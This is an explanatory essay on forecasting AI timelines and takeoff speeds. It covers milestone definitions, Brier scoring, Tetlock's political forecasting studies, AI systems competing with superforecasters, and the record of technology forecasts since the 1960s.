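# Can AI timelines and takeoff speeds be forecast?

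## What is being forecast and how a forecast is judged

AI forecasting is the attempt to estimate when artificial intelligence will reach particular levels of ability, and how fast it will improve after that. An estimate of the date is called a *timeline*, and is usually a probability distribution over years, for instance a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how quickly this happens.

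Published timelines differ by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023, and their pooled answers gave even odds that machines could outdo people at every task by 2047. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, gave even odds of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2033 as of February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026) that by November 2026 the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a small research group, thought AI able to take over AI research would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. These forecasts differ partly because people disagree about the technology and partly because they are putting dates on different events.

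### Arrival, use and speed

A capability arrives when some system first has it, most likely inside the company that built the system. Wide use comes later, once firms have built the capability into their products and routines, and measurable effects on productivity or jobs may come later still. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, gives the example of electricity, where productivity gains across US manufacturing lagged the first adoption by two to four decades. Software can spread much faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), but signing up for a chatbot requires far less change than reorganising a factory around it. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

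How fast AI improves after reaching human level is a separate question. Someone can expect human-level AI in 2028 followed by decades of slow gains, or human-level AI in 2060 followed by a takeoff of a few months. Researchers measure takeoff in different units. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people in virtually every field. He calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic output. He calls a takeoff slow if the economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year. If a laboratory went from human-level AI to superintelligence in six months and the economy then took several years to absorb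 the result, the takeoff would be moderate on Bostrom's scale and could be slow on Christiano's.

### The milestones

AGI is the most loosely defined of the common milestones. It generally means AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people. Sarma and colleagues define it as the ability to do most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is close to the wording of OpenAI's charter and leaves open which work counts. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, uses a much stricter definition that requires physical skill and every human cognitive capability, including the ability to devise a theory like general relativity or found a new genre of art. The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) noted in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* that in January 2026 Hassabis put AGI in this sense five to ten years away, and a few months later he dated AGI to about 2030, give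 or take a year.

Surveys of researchers use the term *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which also has several definitions. Grace and colleagues told respondents that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used "human-level" for the H and required machines only to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines HLMI as being better than humans at every cognitive task, which excludes manual work and so most of robotics. The median forecast under that definition was 2030.

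Grace and colleagues also asked about *full automation of labour*, the point at which, for every occupation, machines could do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. For both milestones, they told respondents to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. The pooled forecast gave HLMI even odds by 2047 and full automation of labour even odds by 2116, 69 years later. This is surprising because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two milestones should nearly coincide. The respondents came from one pool of researchers and answered in the same survey, so later evidence or a different profession cannot explain the gap. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause but suspect a framing effect. They also think some respondents may have taken the labour question to require adoption despite its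 wording. This is plausible, because Sarma and colleagues describe the question that way themselves. A writer could correctly quote either date from this survey, depending on the milestone.

*Transformative AI* is a milestone defined by its effects. It means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters often quantify this, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Transformative AI could in principle arrive before AGI, through narrower systems, or years after it, if firms were slow to adopt the technology.

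Forecasters who use the same definition of AGI can still disagree widely about when it will arrive. 80,000 Hours compares two groups of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, who both used Metaculus's definition. In 2022, one group's median forecast was a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023, the other group, Samotsvety, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. ChatGPT's release between the two forecasts and Samotsvety's special interest in AI could explain part of the gap, but the wording of the definition cannot explain a gap this large.

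By September 2026 people disagreed about whether AGI had already arrived. OpenAI suggested that it might have arrived with the model GPT-6 Astra. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) says that AGI had arrived years earlier by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lacked essential faculties. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. A forecast of "AGI by the end of 2026" would therefore be right or wrong depending on who judged it.

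The usual remedy is to fix criteria in advance, so that a known outcome can settle, or *resolve*, the question. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, for example, proposed ten very different tasks and would count success on eight as strong evidence of generality. But a question that resolves cleanly is seldom exactly the one people care about. 80,000 Hours considers Metaculus's four-condition definition of AGI too strict, because it includes robotics, and also too lax, because a system could satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

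### What makes a forecast good

The claim that AI timelines can be forecast could mean that forecasters' probabilities match how often things happen, that forecasters can tell likely events from unlikely ones, that they predict more accurately than a simple rule, or only that their forecasts are good enough to act on. A forecaster can meet one of these standards and fail another.

*Calibration* is the match between probabilities and frequencies: of the events a calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% happen. *Discrimination* is giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. The *Brier score* reflects both. For each question, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square it, and average over all the questions:

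Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who says 50% to everything gets 0.25.

Suppose Ann and Ben each forecast ten events, three of which happen. Ann says 30% every time. She scores (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21. Ben says 60% for five events, three of which happen, and 5% for the other five, none of which do. He scores (3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6² + 5 × 0.05²) / 10, or about 0.12. Both are roughly calibrated: Ann's 30% matches the overall frequency exactly, Ben's 60% matches three out of five, and none out of five is as close to 5% as five events allow. But only Ben's forecasts help someone who wants to know which events to expect.

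The figure of 0.21 is the variance of the outcomes (0.3 × 0.7), which no forecaster can change. Ben's advantage comes from sorting the questions, which takes off 0.09, while his slight miscalibration adds back about 0.001. If he had said 90% instead of 60%, he would have sorted the questions just as well but scored 0.17, so overconfidence would have halved his lead over Ann.

Forecasters cannot expect to improve their scores by reporting probabilities they don't believe. If Ben believes an event has probability *p* and says *q*, his expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is lowest when *q* equals *p*.

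A Brier score is hard to interpret by itself, because some sets of questions are much easier than others. Evaluators therefore compare it with the score of a *baseline*, a simple rule such as "no change", "the trend continues" or "always state the overall frequency". Ann's answers match the last rule, and Ben's score is 42% lower than hers. (Ann's rule is hard to beat because it uses the 30% frequency, which a real forecaster would not know beforehand.) The choice of baseline matters a lot for AI. In a decade of rapid progress, almost anyone optimistic about AI will beat "no change", so "the trend continues" is a more informative baseline.

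Whether a forecast is good enough to act on depends on the decision. A precaution that costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $20 million is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is above 5%. A forecaster who cannot tell a 20% chance from a 60% chance is precise enough for this decision, because both are above 5%. The same forecaster would not help an investor whose profit depends on whether a product arrives in 2029 or 2033.

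### Why takeoff is hard to score

Calibration and discrimination can only be measured across many forecasts, but takeoff, if it happens, will probably happen only once. Nobody can check whether takeoffs given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Splitting a timeline into yearly questions does not solve this problem, because "by 2028", "by 2029" and "by 2030" all depend on the same event, and a forecaster who is badly wrong about it will be wrong on most of the questions.

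Forecasts are also hard to judge because the wait can be long. One with its midpoint in 2047 may stay unresolved for decades, although some forecasters no longer see the event as distant. According to Mowshowitz, the AI Futures Project's members give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028, a forecast that can be checked soon. Even then, people may disagree about the criteria, as the difference between Bostrom's and Christiano's definitions shows, and outsiders might not be able to see a takeoff inside a company while it is happening. A good record on other questions cannot replace a result on this one. Sarma and colleagues warn that people who are well calibrated on short, precise questions may be poorly calibrated on long, vague ones.

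A single outcome still carries some information. If one forecaster gave an event a 50% chance and another gave it 10%, and the event happens, the evidence favours the first by 5 to 1, the ratio of the two probabilities. An observer who had trusted the two equally should now favour the first at odds of 5 to 1, and one who had favoured the second at 4 to 1 should now lean slightly towards the first, at 5 to 4. If the event does not happen, the evidence favours the second forecaster, but only by 90 to 50, or 1.8 to 1. So if 2027 ends without HLMI, that will count only modestly in favour of the researchers' 10% over somebody else's 50%. The ratio only compares forecasters, so the event's happening would not show that 50% was the right probability, and a third forecaster who had said 95% would come out further ahead.

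Parts of a takeoff may become measurable before the whole. In 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated how much AI was speeding up work at the AI company Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. His forecast seems to have been too low, though the two ranges meet at 1.3.

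### What forecasters draw on

No established method exists for forecasting AI, and Grace and colleagues conclude that people must combine several noisy ones. A forecaster can start from a *base rate*, the frequency with which events of some kind have happened, but it is hard to choose which kind of event, or *reference class*, to use. Treating AI as one more computer technology suggests a very different rate from treating it as a successor to farming and industry. A forecaster can also extend a trend, such as the growth in computing power used to train leading models, which has been roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. This assumes that whatever drove the trend will continue to drive it.

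Experts can consider evidence that trend lines leave out, but AI researchers may have no particular skill at prediction. Pooling many people's forecasts, called aggregation, helps because the Brier score of an average forecast is never worse than the average of the individual scores. If two people say 30% and 70% and the event happens, their scores average 0.29, while the average forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Pooling doesn't correct an error that all the forecasters share.

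A forecaster can also break a question into parts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes an AI forecasting system that gave a 7% chance of halving US respiratory infections by 2040. Its explanation listed several things that had to go right: the biology of some 200 viruses, the timing of trials and approval, public take-up, and the measurement of the result. If four such steps each have a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones succeed, the chance of all four is about 6%. An estimate made this way can be too low if the forecaster overlooks a way the event could happen. The system's explanation assumed no help from transformative AI, which could make several of the steps easier at once.

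In an explicit model, the modeller writes down estimates of inputs such as how much computing power a human-level system would need, what that power will cost and how much companies will spend on it, then calculates a date from them. Critics can change one input and see how far the date moves. If it moves by decades, the date depends mostly on the modeller's guess about that input.

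## Political forecasting tournaments and how far ahead they work

Most of what researchers know about human forecasting comes from studies of political forecasts. Since the 1980s, psychologists have asked people for probabilities on elections, wars, treaties and economic figures, then scored the answers against the outcomes. They have a great deal of data on forecasts of up to about a year, but very little on forecasts of ten years or more, which is the range of many AI timelines.

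### Experts against simple rules

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist then at Berkeley, began studying political forecasts in 1984, during a debate about the Soviet Union. Liberals feared that Ronald Reagan's policies would drive the Soviet leadership back towards Stalinism, while conservatives thought the Soviet system could not change. Neither side foresaw Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, but both could explain them afterwards, conservatives by crediting Reagan and liberals by saying the Soviet economy had been failing anyway. To avoid such hindsight, Tetlock asked experts to give probabilities in advance. By 2003 he had collected about 82,000 forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Most of the questions were about events one to five years ahead.

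Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) showed that the experts it studied were overconfident. Events they called 85% likely happened roughly 65–70% of the time. Specialists did little better in their own fields than experts from other fields did. The experts also had trouble beating a rule that extrapolated base rates, at least for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators.

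Popular accounts turned this into the claim that experts forecast no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) replies that the book did not show this, or that forecasting is futile beyond five years. Accuracy fell as events became more distant, but the book had no data on forecasts more than five years ahead.

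Tetlock also sorted the experts by how they thought. He called people who explain most things with one big idea *hedgehogs* and people who draw on many smaller ideas *foxes*, terms he took from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Foxes were better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own specialities, perhaps because knowing more helped them build a more convincing story around their one idea. Thinking style predicted accuracy better than profession, experience or political views.

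### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started a four-year tournament among five university-based teams. According to *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, thousands of forecasters made more than a million forecasts on questions that typically resolved within 12 months. One early question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. The Good Judgment Project, the team of Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, forecast most accurately in each of the first two years.

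Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe how it did so. The project recruited volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree, 2,246 of them in the first year, and randomly assigned them to different conditions. Some took a 45-minute course in probability, which taught them to look for reference classes, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Some worked alone, and others joined online teams of up to 25 people who shared information and criticised each other's reasoning. After the first year, the project put the top 2%, the 60 people who became the original superforecasters, in five teams of their own.

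The table gives average Brier scores from the second year for questions open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues used a version that runs from 0 to 2, so each figure here is half the published one.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Individuals, probability training | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
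| Teams, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Teams, probability training | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle weeks, trained individuals had 8% less error than untrained individuals, untrained teams 18% less, and trained teams 28% less. Superforecasters had 32% less error than trained teams. Other estimates are similar or somewhat lower. Tetlock and colleagues put the benefit of picking superforecasters at 25–40% and the benefit of training at 8–12%, citing for the latter the four years of experiments in Chang, Chen and colleagues' *Developing expert political judgment* (2016). Pharmacy Times' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds* puts the benefit of teams at about 10%.

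The project then pooled the forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones and to people with good records. It also pushed the average away from 50%, so that 70% might become 85%. The reasoning is that if five people each reach 70% from a different kind of evidence, the combined evidence justifies a higher figure. This helped overall, although it occasionally went badly wrong. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Philip Tetlock, March 8, 2016* (2016), Tetlock estimates that an algorithm pooling about 300 ordinary good forecasters can be nearly as accurate as a group of about ten superforecasters.

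*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the scores of the top 2% did not slip back towards the average, two years in a row, as they should have if these forecasters had merely been lucky in the first year. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) found that the more accurate of 743 participants tended to score higher on cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness. This open-mindedness is close to the trait Tetlock had earlier found in foxes.

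The reasons for the superforecasters' success are less certain than the success itself. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a later reanalysis in *Psychological Science*, used a statistical model to estimate each person's underlying ability. Once the model controlled for other variables, the effects of teams and training on ability shrank, vanished or in some cases reversed. Superforecasters also differed from others in how strategically they responded, which makes it hard to say what their skill consists of. Mellers and colleagues had already checked whether trained people and teams did better only because they forecast later or updated more often, and the effects remained after both checks. There is therefore strong evidence that some people forecast better than others, but weaker evidence that a short course will improve someone's forecasting.

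The project's most relevant result for long-range forecasting is a 2015 finding by Mellers and colleagues that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell what would happen from what would not as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead (described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). The table shows a similar pattern, with superforecasters scoring slightly better in a question's first week than untrained individuals did in its last.

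The project's questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and none for longer than 418, so the data can't show that superforecasters would do as well at 25 years as others do at five. *How feasible is long-range forecasting?* says that an extrapolation of the project's results is at least compatible with accuracy declining "fairly slowly" over longer periods, but that we cannot know.

### Forecasts 25 years ahead

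One small study covers longer periods. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock asked some of his forecasters for probabilities over 5, 10 and 25 years, and by 2022 all these periods had ended. Few researchers expected any skill at 25 years, so the exercise was a sideline, with 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997.

Tetlock and colleagues deliberately asked about things that change slowly. A question as hard as who would be US president in 25 years would have favored people who think long-range forecasting is impossible, and one as easy as whether Iceland would build a nuclear weapon would have favored their opponents. They therefore chose two subjects in which change happened in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. One was whether particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and prove it with a test explosion. The other, which they asked about only in 1997, was whether borders would move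 or regions secede.

They compared specialists, meaning people who had worked professionally on the subject, with other highly educated forecasters. They also compared both groups with a rule of always forecasting the period's true frequency of change, which nobody knew in advance. The Brier scores, on the 0-to-1 scale, were as follows.

| Subject and forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
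| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: non-specialists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: true frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: non-specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: true frequency | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Specialists clearly did better than non-specialists at forecasting nuclear weapons. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare nuclear weapons and 9% to the rest, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. Even at 25 years, the specialists had half the error of the frequency rule. Specialist knowledge made no difference in forecasting borders, where both groups beat the frequency rule by about a third at five years but only by about an eighth at 25.

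Brier scores tend to worsen over longer periods even if skill doesn't, because more events happen and the outcomes become more uncertain. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, therefore separately measured discrimination, which is how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case where the event happened than to one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. As the forecast period grew from 5 to 25 years, the nuclear specialists fell only from 0.98 to 0.97, and the non-specialists from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups fell from 0.86 to 0.75, a large loss, though 0.75 is still much better than guessing.

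The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that specialist knowledge helped only with forecasts about nuclear weapons because it helps most when events follow regular causes that outsiders can't easily see. A country needs particular materials, technology and motives to build a bomb, and specialists know what to look for. Borders move for many different local reasons, and hardly anyone is an expert on Sudan, Quebec and the Caucasus at once. Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, similarly argues that news readers miss or misread technical details of weapons programmes and so overestimate how easy a bomb is to build. This fits the forecasts for Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Saudi Arabia, where non-specialists gave higher probabilities than specialists did in every case.

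The nuclear result is encouraging, but it depends on only three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The main statistical test treats 126 combinations of country and period as separate data points, although forecasts for the same country over 5, 10 and 25 years are closely related. The forecasters spent only about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge all this, and that they picked easy questions in a fairly calm period of history.

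They also fitted a curve to the scores and extended it. On this projection, border forecasts become no better than always saying 50% soon after 50 years, while the nuclear specialists still beat that rule after a century. This is nearly the only evidence for long-range skill, and I would put little weight on it because the curve is fitted to three time points and always saying 50% is a very poor strategy for rare events.

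### What carries over to AI

People who forecast the arrival of AGI have no series of such events to practise on, so they lack most of what helped the political forecasters. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers had 199 questions in two years, most of which closed within months. They could therefore see their scores and correct themselves, and the project could identify the good forecasters.

Forecasters of AGI also lack base rates. Someone forecasting whether a prime minister will lose office this year can count how often prime ministers have lost office before. By 1988, several countries had built nuclear weapons and others had tried and given up, so specialists knew what a weapons programme required. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what AGI requires.

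A better comparison for AI takeoff is a question Tetlock asked in 1997 about nuclear war, which had not happened since 1945. Specialists in nuclear proliferation put the chance of someone using a nuclear weapon in combat at 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25. Non-specialists said 13% and 18%. No such use happened, so the specialists scored better. If one had happened before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against the non-specialists' 0.73. Since history ran only once, the scores can't show whether the risk was tiny or the world was lucky. The two groups gave almost the same probabilities for longer periods, about 30% within 50 years and 40% within 100, so knowing which group had forecast better did not help in estimating those risks.

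Open Philanthropy recorded Tetlock's suggestion for such cases, which is to write clusters of short-range questions whose answers would show which long-term path the world is on. His 2016 examples for AI included new feats like AlphaGo's victory at the board game Go, and driverless Ubers by the end of 2017. For questions such as the date of strong AI, he recommended that each side propose indicators it expects to forecast more accurately than the other side. Forecasters would again get frequent feedback on their predictions of the indicators, but they would still have to judge how relevant an indicator such as driverless taxis is to AGI.

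One lesson that does carry over is to check whether probabilities for different periods fit together. If the chance of an event is *f* in each period and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens within *T* periods is

P = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

If the risk of an event stays constant, a forecaster who gives it a 20% chance in five years should give it 36% in ten years and 67% in 25. In the 25-year study, most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or more raised it too little for the longer periods. Tetlock told Open Philanthropy that typical forecasters barely distinguish between three, six and twelve months, while superforecasters do. Constant risk is a doubtful assumption for AI, because the chance in a given year should depend on how far the technology has come. But someone whose 5-year and 25-year probabilities are nearly equal should at least be able to explain why the risk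 would fall so sharply after year five.

It is less clear whether Tetlock's advice to think like a fox applies to AI. Astral Codex Ten notes that superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and that some experts wonder whether AI is an exception to the usual rule. Forecasters usually do best by starting from a historical base rate and adjusting a little. In AI, people with one big idea, that more computing power and data reliably produce better systems, may have done better. Other experts think superforecasters made one large error that affected many related questions at once, and expect the usual method to work well again.

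### AI systems as forecasters

By 2026 AI systems were competing with the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, to which Tetlock belongs, runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters. Its questions are either *dataset questions*, which a program generates from data series such as share prices, or *market questions*, which come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events.

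In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were probably as accurate as superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several language models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. The institute also reported that Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no publicly named system had done before.

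Parity here means that the test did not detect a difference. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if the system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a shortfall at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 41% of the time. The figure was about 15% for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, which is weaker support for equality but still not evidence of a gap by the usual standard.

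Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the comparison in *Not So Fast*. The human forecasts date from July 2024. The AI systems have answered different questions since then, and the institute corrects for this with a statistical adjustment that it admits grows less reliable over time. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, which is not how they normally work. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but these are fair points. In the Good Judgment Project's own data, people in teams did better than people working alone, and everyone improved as a question neared its end. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

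Good Judgment's other complaint is that AI systems may be copying the market price. Forecasters on ForecastBench see the current price, and an earlier analysis by the institute found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026) recalculated the August results in *The copier line* and found that none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters clearly beat the price. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. The copying problem therefore weakens the claim that AI has good independent judgement, but the superforecasters did not demonstrate much on these questions either.

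Live competitions don't rely on an old human baseline. The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, and on 5 September 2026 an AI system won it for the first time, as Hindustan Times reported. Other AI systems came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches because they are not strict head-to-head tests.

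Metaculus runs a stricter comparison called FutureEval, in which teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a lead of 1.25 points for spring 2026 and 0.26 for summer. The summer lead is not statistically significant (p = 0.935), but that doesn't prove the teams are equal. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives a 95% range of roughly 11 to 29 points for the 2025 result, and if the summer result was similarly uncertain, the true difference could be several points in either direction. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

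Good Judgment had cited the professionals' large lead on Metaculus as evidence for its side, but that lead is now gone. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027, which no longer looks too early. However, the choice of bots matters. A team of all 274 bots scored 12 points per question below the professionals, so adding many weaker forecasters made the pooled forecast worse.

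### Longer ranges and conditional questions

These AI results all come from short-range questions. Metaculus's contests last a season. ForecastBench includes longer questions, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out that only a fraction of its questions had resolved by March 2026, mostly those with the shortest horizons. Nobody has yet scored AI systems on forecasts made ten years ahead, and the 25-year study covers only people.

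One way to avoid the wait would be to give an AI system only information from, say, 1990 or earlier and ask it about the decades that followed. This could in principle produce thousands of scored long-range forecasts in a week, but it is difficult to keep later knowledge out. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this as a reason to distrust existing claims of superhuman accuracy on past events, since many of the researchers behind them admit that later information leaked in.

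No one knows how much forecasting can still improve. If the best human forecasters are already close to the limit of what is predictable, AI systems will soon level off. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best humans, and suggests that the limit depends on the subject. Sports leagues try to keep matches unpredictable, but someone who understood AI and economics well enough might be able to predict with near certainty whether AI will take most jobs by 2050. No human or AI forecaster has shown that kind of understanding.

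The most useful questions for policy are often conditional, such as how likely Y would be if a government did X. Poast argues that good theories in international relations make such predictions. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to instability and war, on the assumption that NATO would dissolve. NATO expanded instead. Many people count the forecast as a failure, but Poast thinks it looks quite accurate given that assumption. It would be safer to say that nobody can score it, because the condition never came true.

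The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. According to Astral Codex Ten, experts at the institute think the systems have improved but are still behind the top superforecasters. Conditional forecasts can also mislead about causes. For example, a recession might be more likely if the opposition wins an election, but only because a weak economy helps the opposition win. To study this problem, the institute uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to see what would have happened otherwise.

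## Expert predictions of technology since the 1960s

Technology forecasters have published predictions with specific dates for decades, and many of those dates have passed. Most forecasters had no plan for scoring the results, so later researchers had to decide which statements counted as predictions and what would make them true. They report success rates from 3% to 100%.

### The RAND study of 1964

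For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked 82 experts, about half of them RAND staff or consultants, to forecast science, population, automation, space, war and weapons up to 50 years ahead. They used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer rounds of questionnaires anonymously. Between rounds, the organisers send everyone a summary of the answers and of the reasons for unusual ones. The method is meant to avoid the problems of meetings, where people may defer to a famous colleague, follow the majority or cling to an opinion because they have already stated it in public.

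Each of the six panels answered four questionnaires, about two months apart. The science panel began by naming inventions that were urgently needed and feasible within 50 years, which produced a list of 49. In the second round, members gave the probability that each invention would arrive in various periods. Gordon and Helmer used these answers to find the year by which each member thought an invention had a 50% chance of arriving, then took the median. In the third round, they told the panel where it broadly agreed, asked dissenters for their reasons, and repeated 17 of the disputed questions, some reworded. In the last round, they presented the majority's view alongside the minority's reasons and asked for final dates.

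The panel's answers converged when questions were repeated. On a typical question, the range covering the middle half of the answers shrank to five-eighths of its original width. But people can converge on a wrong answer, and some medians moved a long way. The median date for widespread use of personality-changing drugs went from 2050 to 2000 to 1983. Gordon and Helmer couldn't tell how much of this movement came from persuasion and how much from new wording or changes in the panel's membership.

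These are four of the final forecasts.

| Development | Median date | Middle half of answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communications | 1968 | 1967–1970 | Achieved in 1969 |
| Reliable weather forecasts | 1975 | 1972–1988 | Depends on what "reliable" means |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No working power plant by 2000 |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | None by 2000 |

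The satellite forecast was good, but it was made only four years ahead, when engineers were already building the system. The experts also expected a permanent Moon base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984. Neither had happened by then, and nobody had walked on the Moon since 1972. The space panel seems to have based its dates on the official timetable, and the money for it ran out.

The population panel expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, about a billion too few. Its members expected birth control to spread, so they lowered a simple extrapolation of past growth, but they lowered it too much. They also expected about 8 billion people by 2100, a number the world had nearly reached by 2020.

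*How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), RAND's own retrospective, counts oral contraceptives, artificial organs and automatic translation among the successes. This is generous. For example, the 1964 experts expected translating machines to be improving world communication by 1984, but only crude translation programs existed by then, and fluent ones arrived some three decades later. The prediction is right only if the date doesn't matter or crude translation is enough.

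In *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling later asked contributors to a 1969 Delphi study to review their own predictions. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many contributors had lost faith in the whole project.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist and co-founder of the Hudson Institute, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*. The book lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each prediction from 1 (remarkable, and had come true) to 5 (made the judges wonder what the forecasters had been thinking). About 45 of the 100 averaged 2 or lower, which counted as correct.

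The judges gave their best ratings to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and many applications of lasers. They gave their worst to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap defences against ballistic missiles. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field.

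Albright attributes this to sustained trends in computing, already visible in 1967, of rising capability and falling cost. This is probably part of the answer, but it is easier to tell which trends will last in hindsight than in advance. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, points out that someone in 1966 who extrapolated the historical pace of change in materials, transport and drugs would have expected far more progress than occurred. Those trends had also looked sustained. Electronics was the one large area where the same method would have predicted too little.

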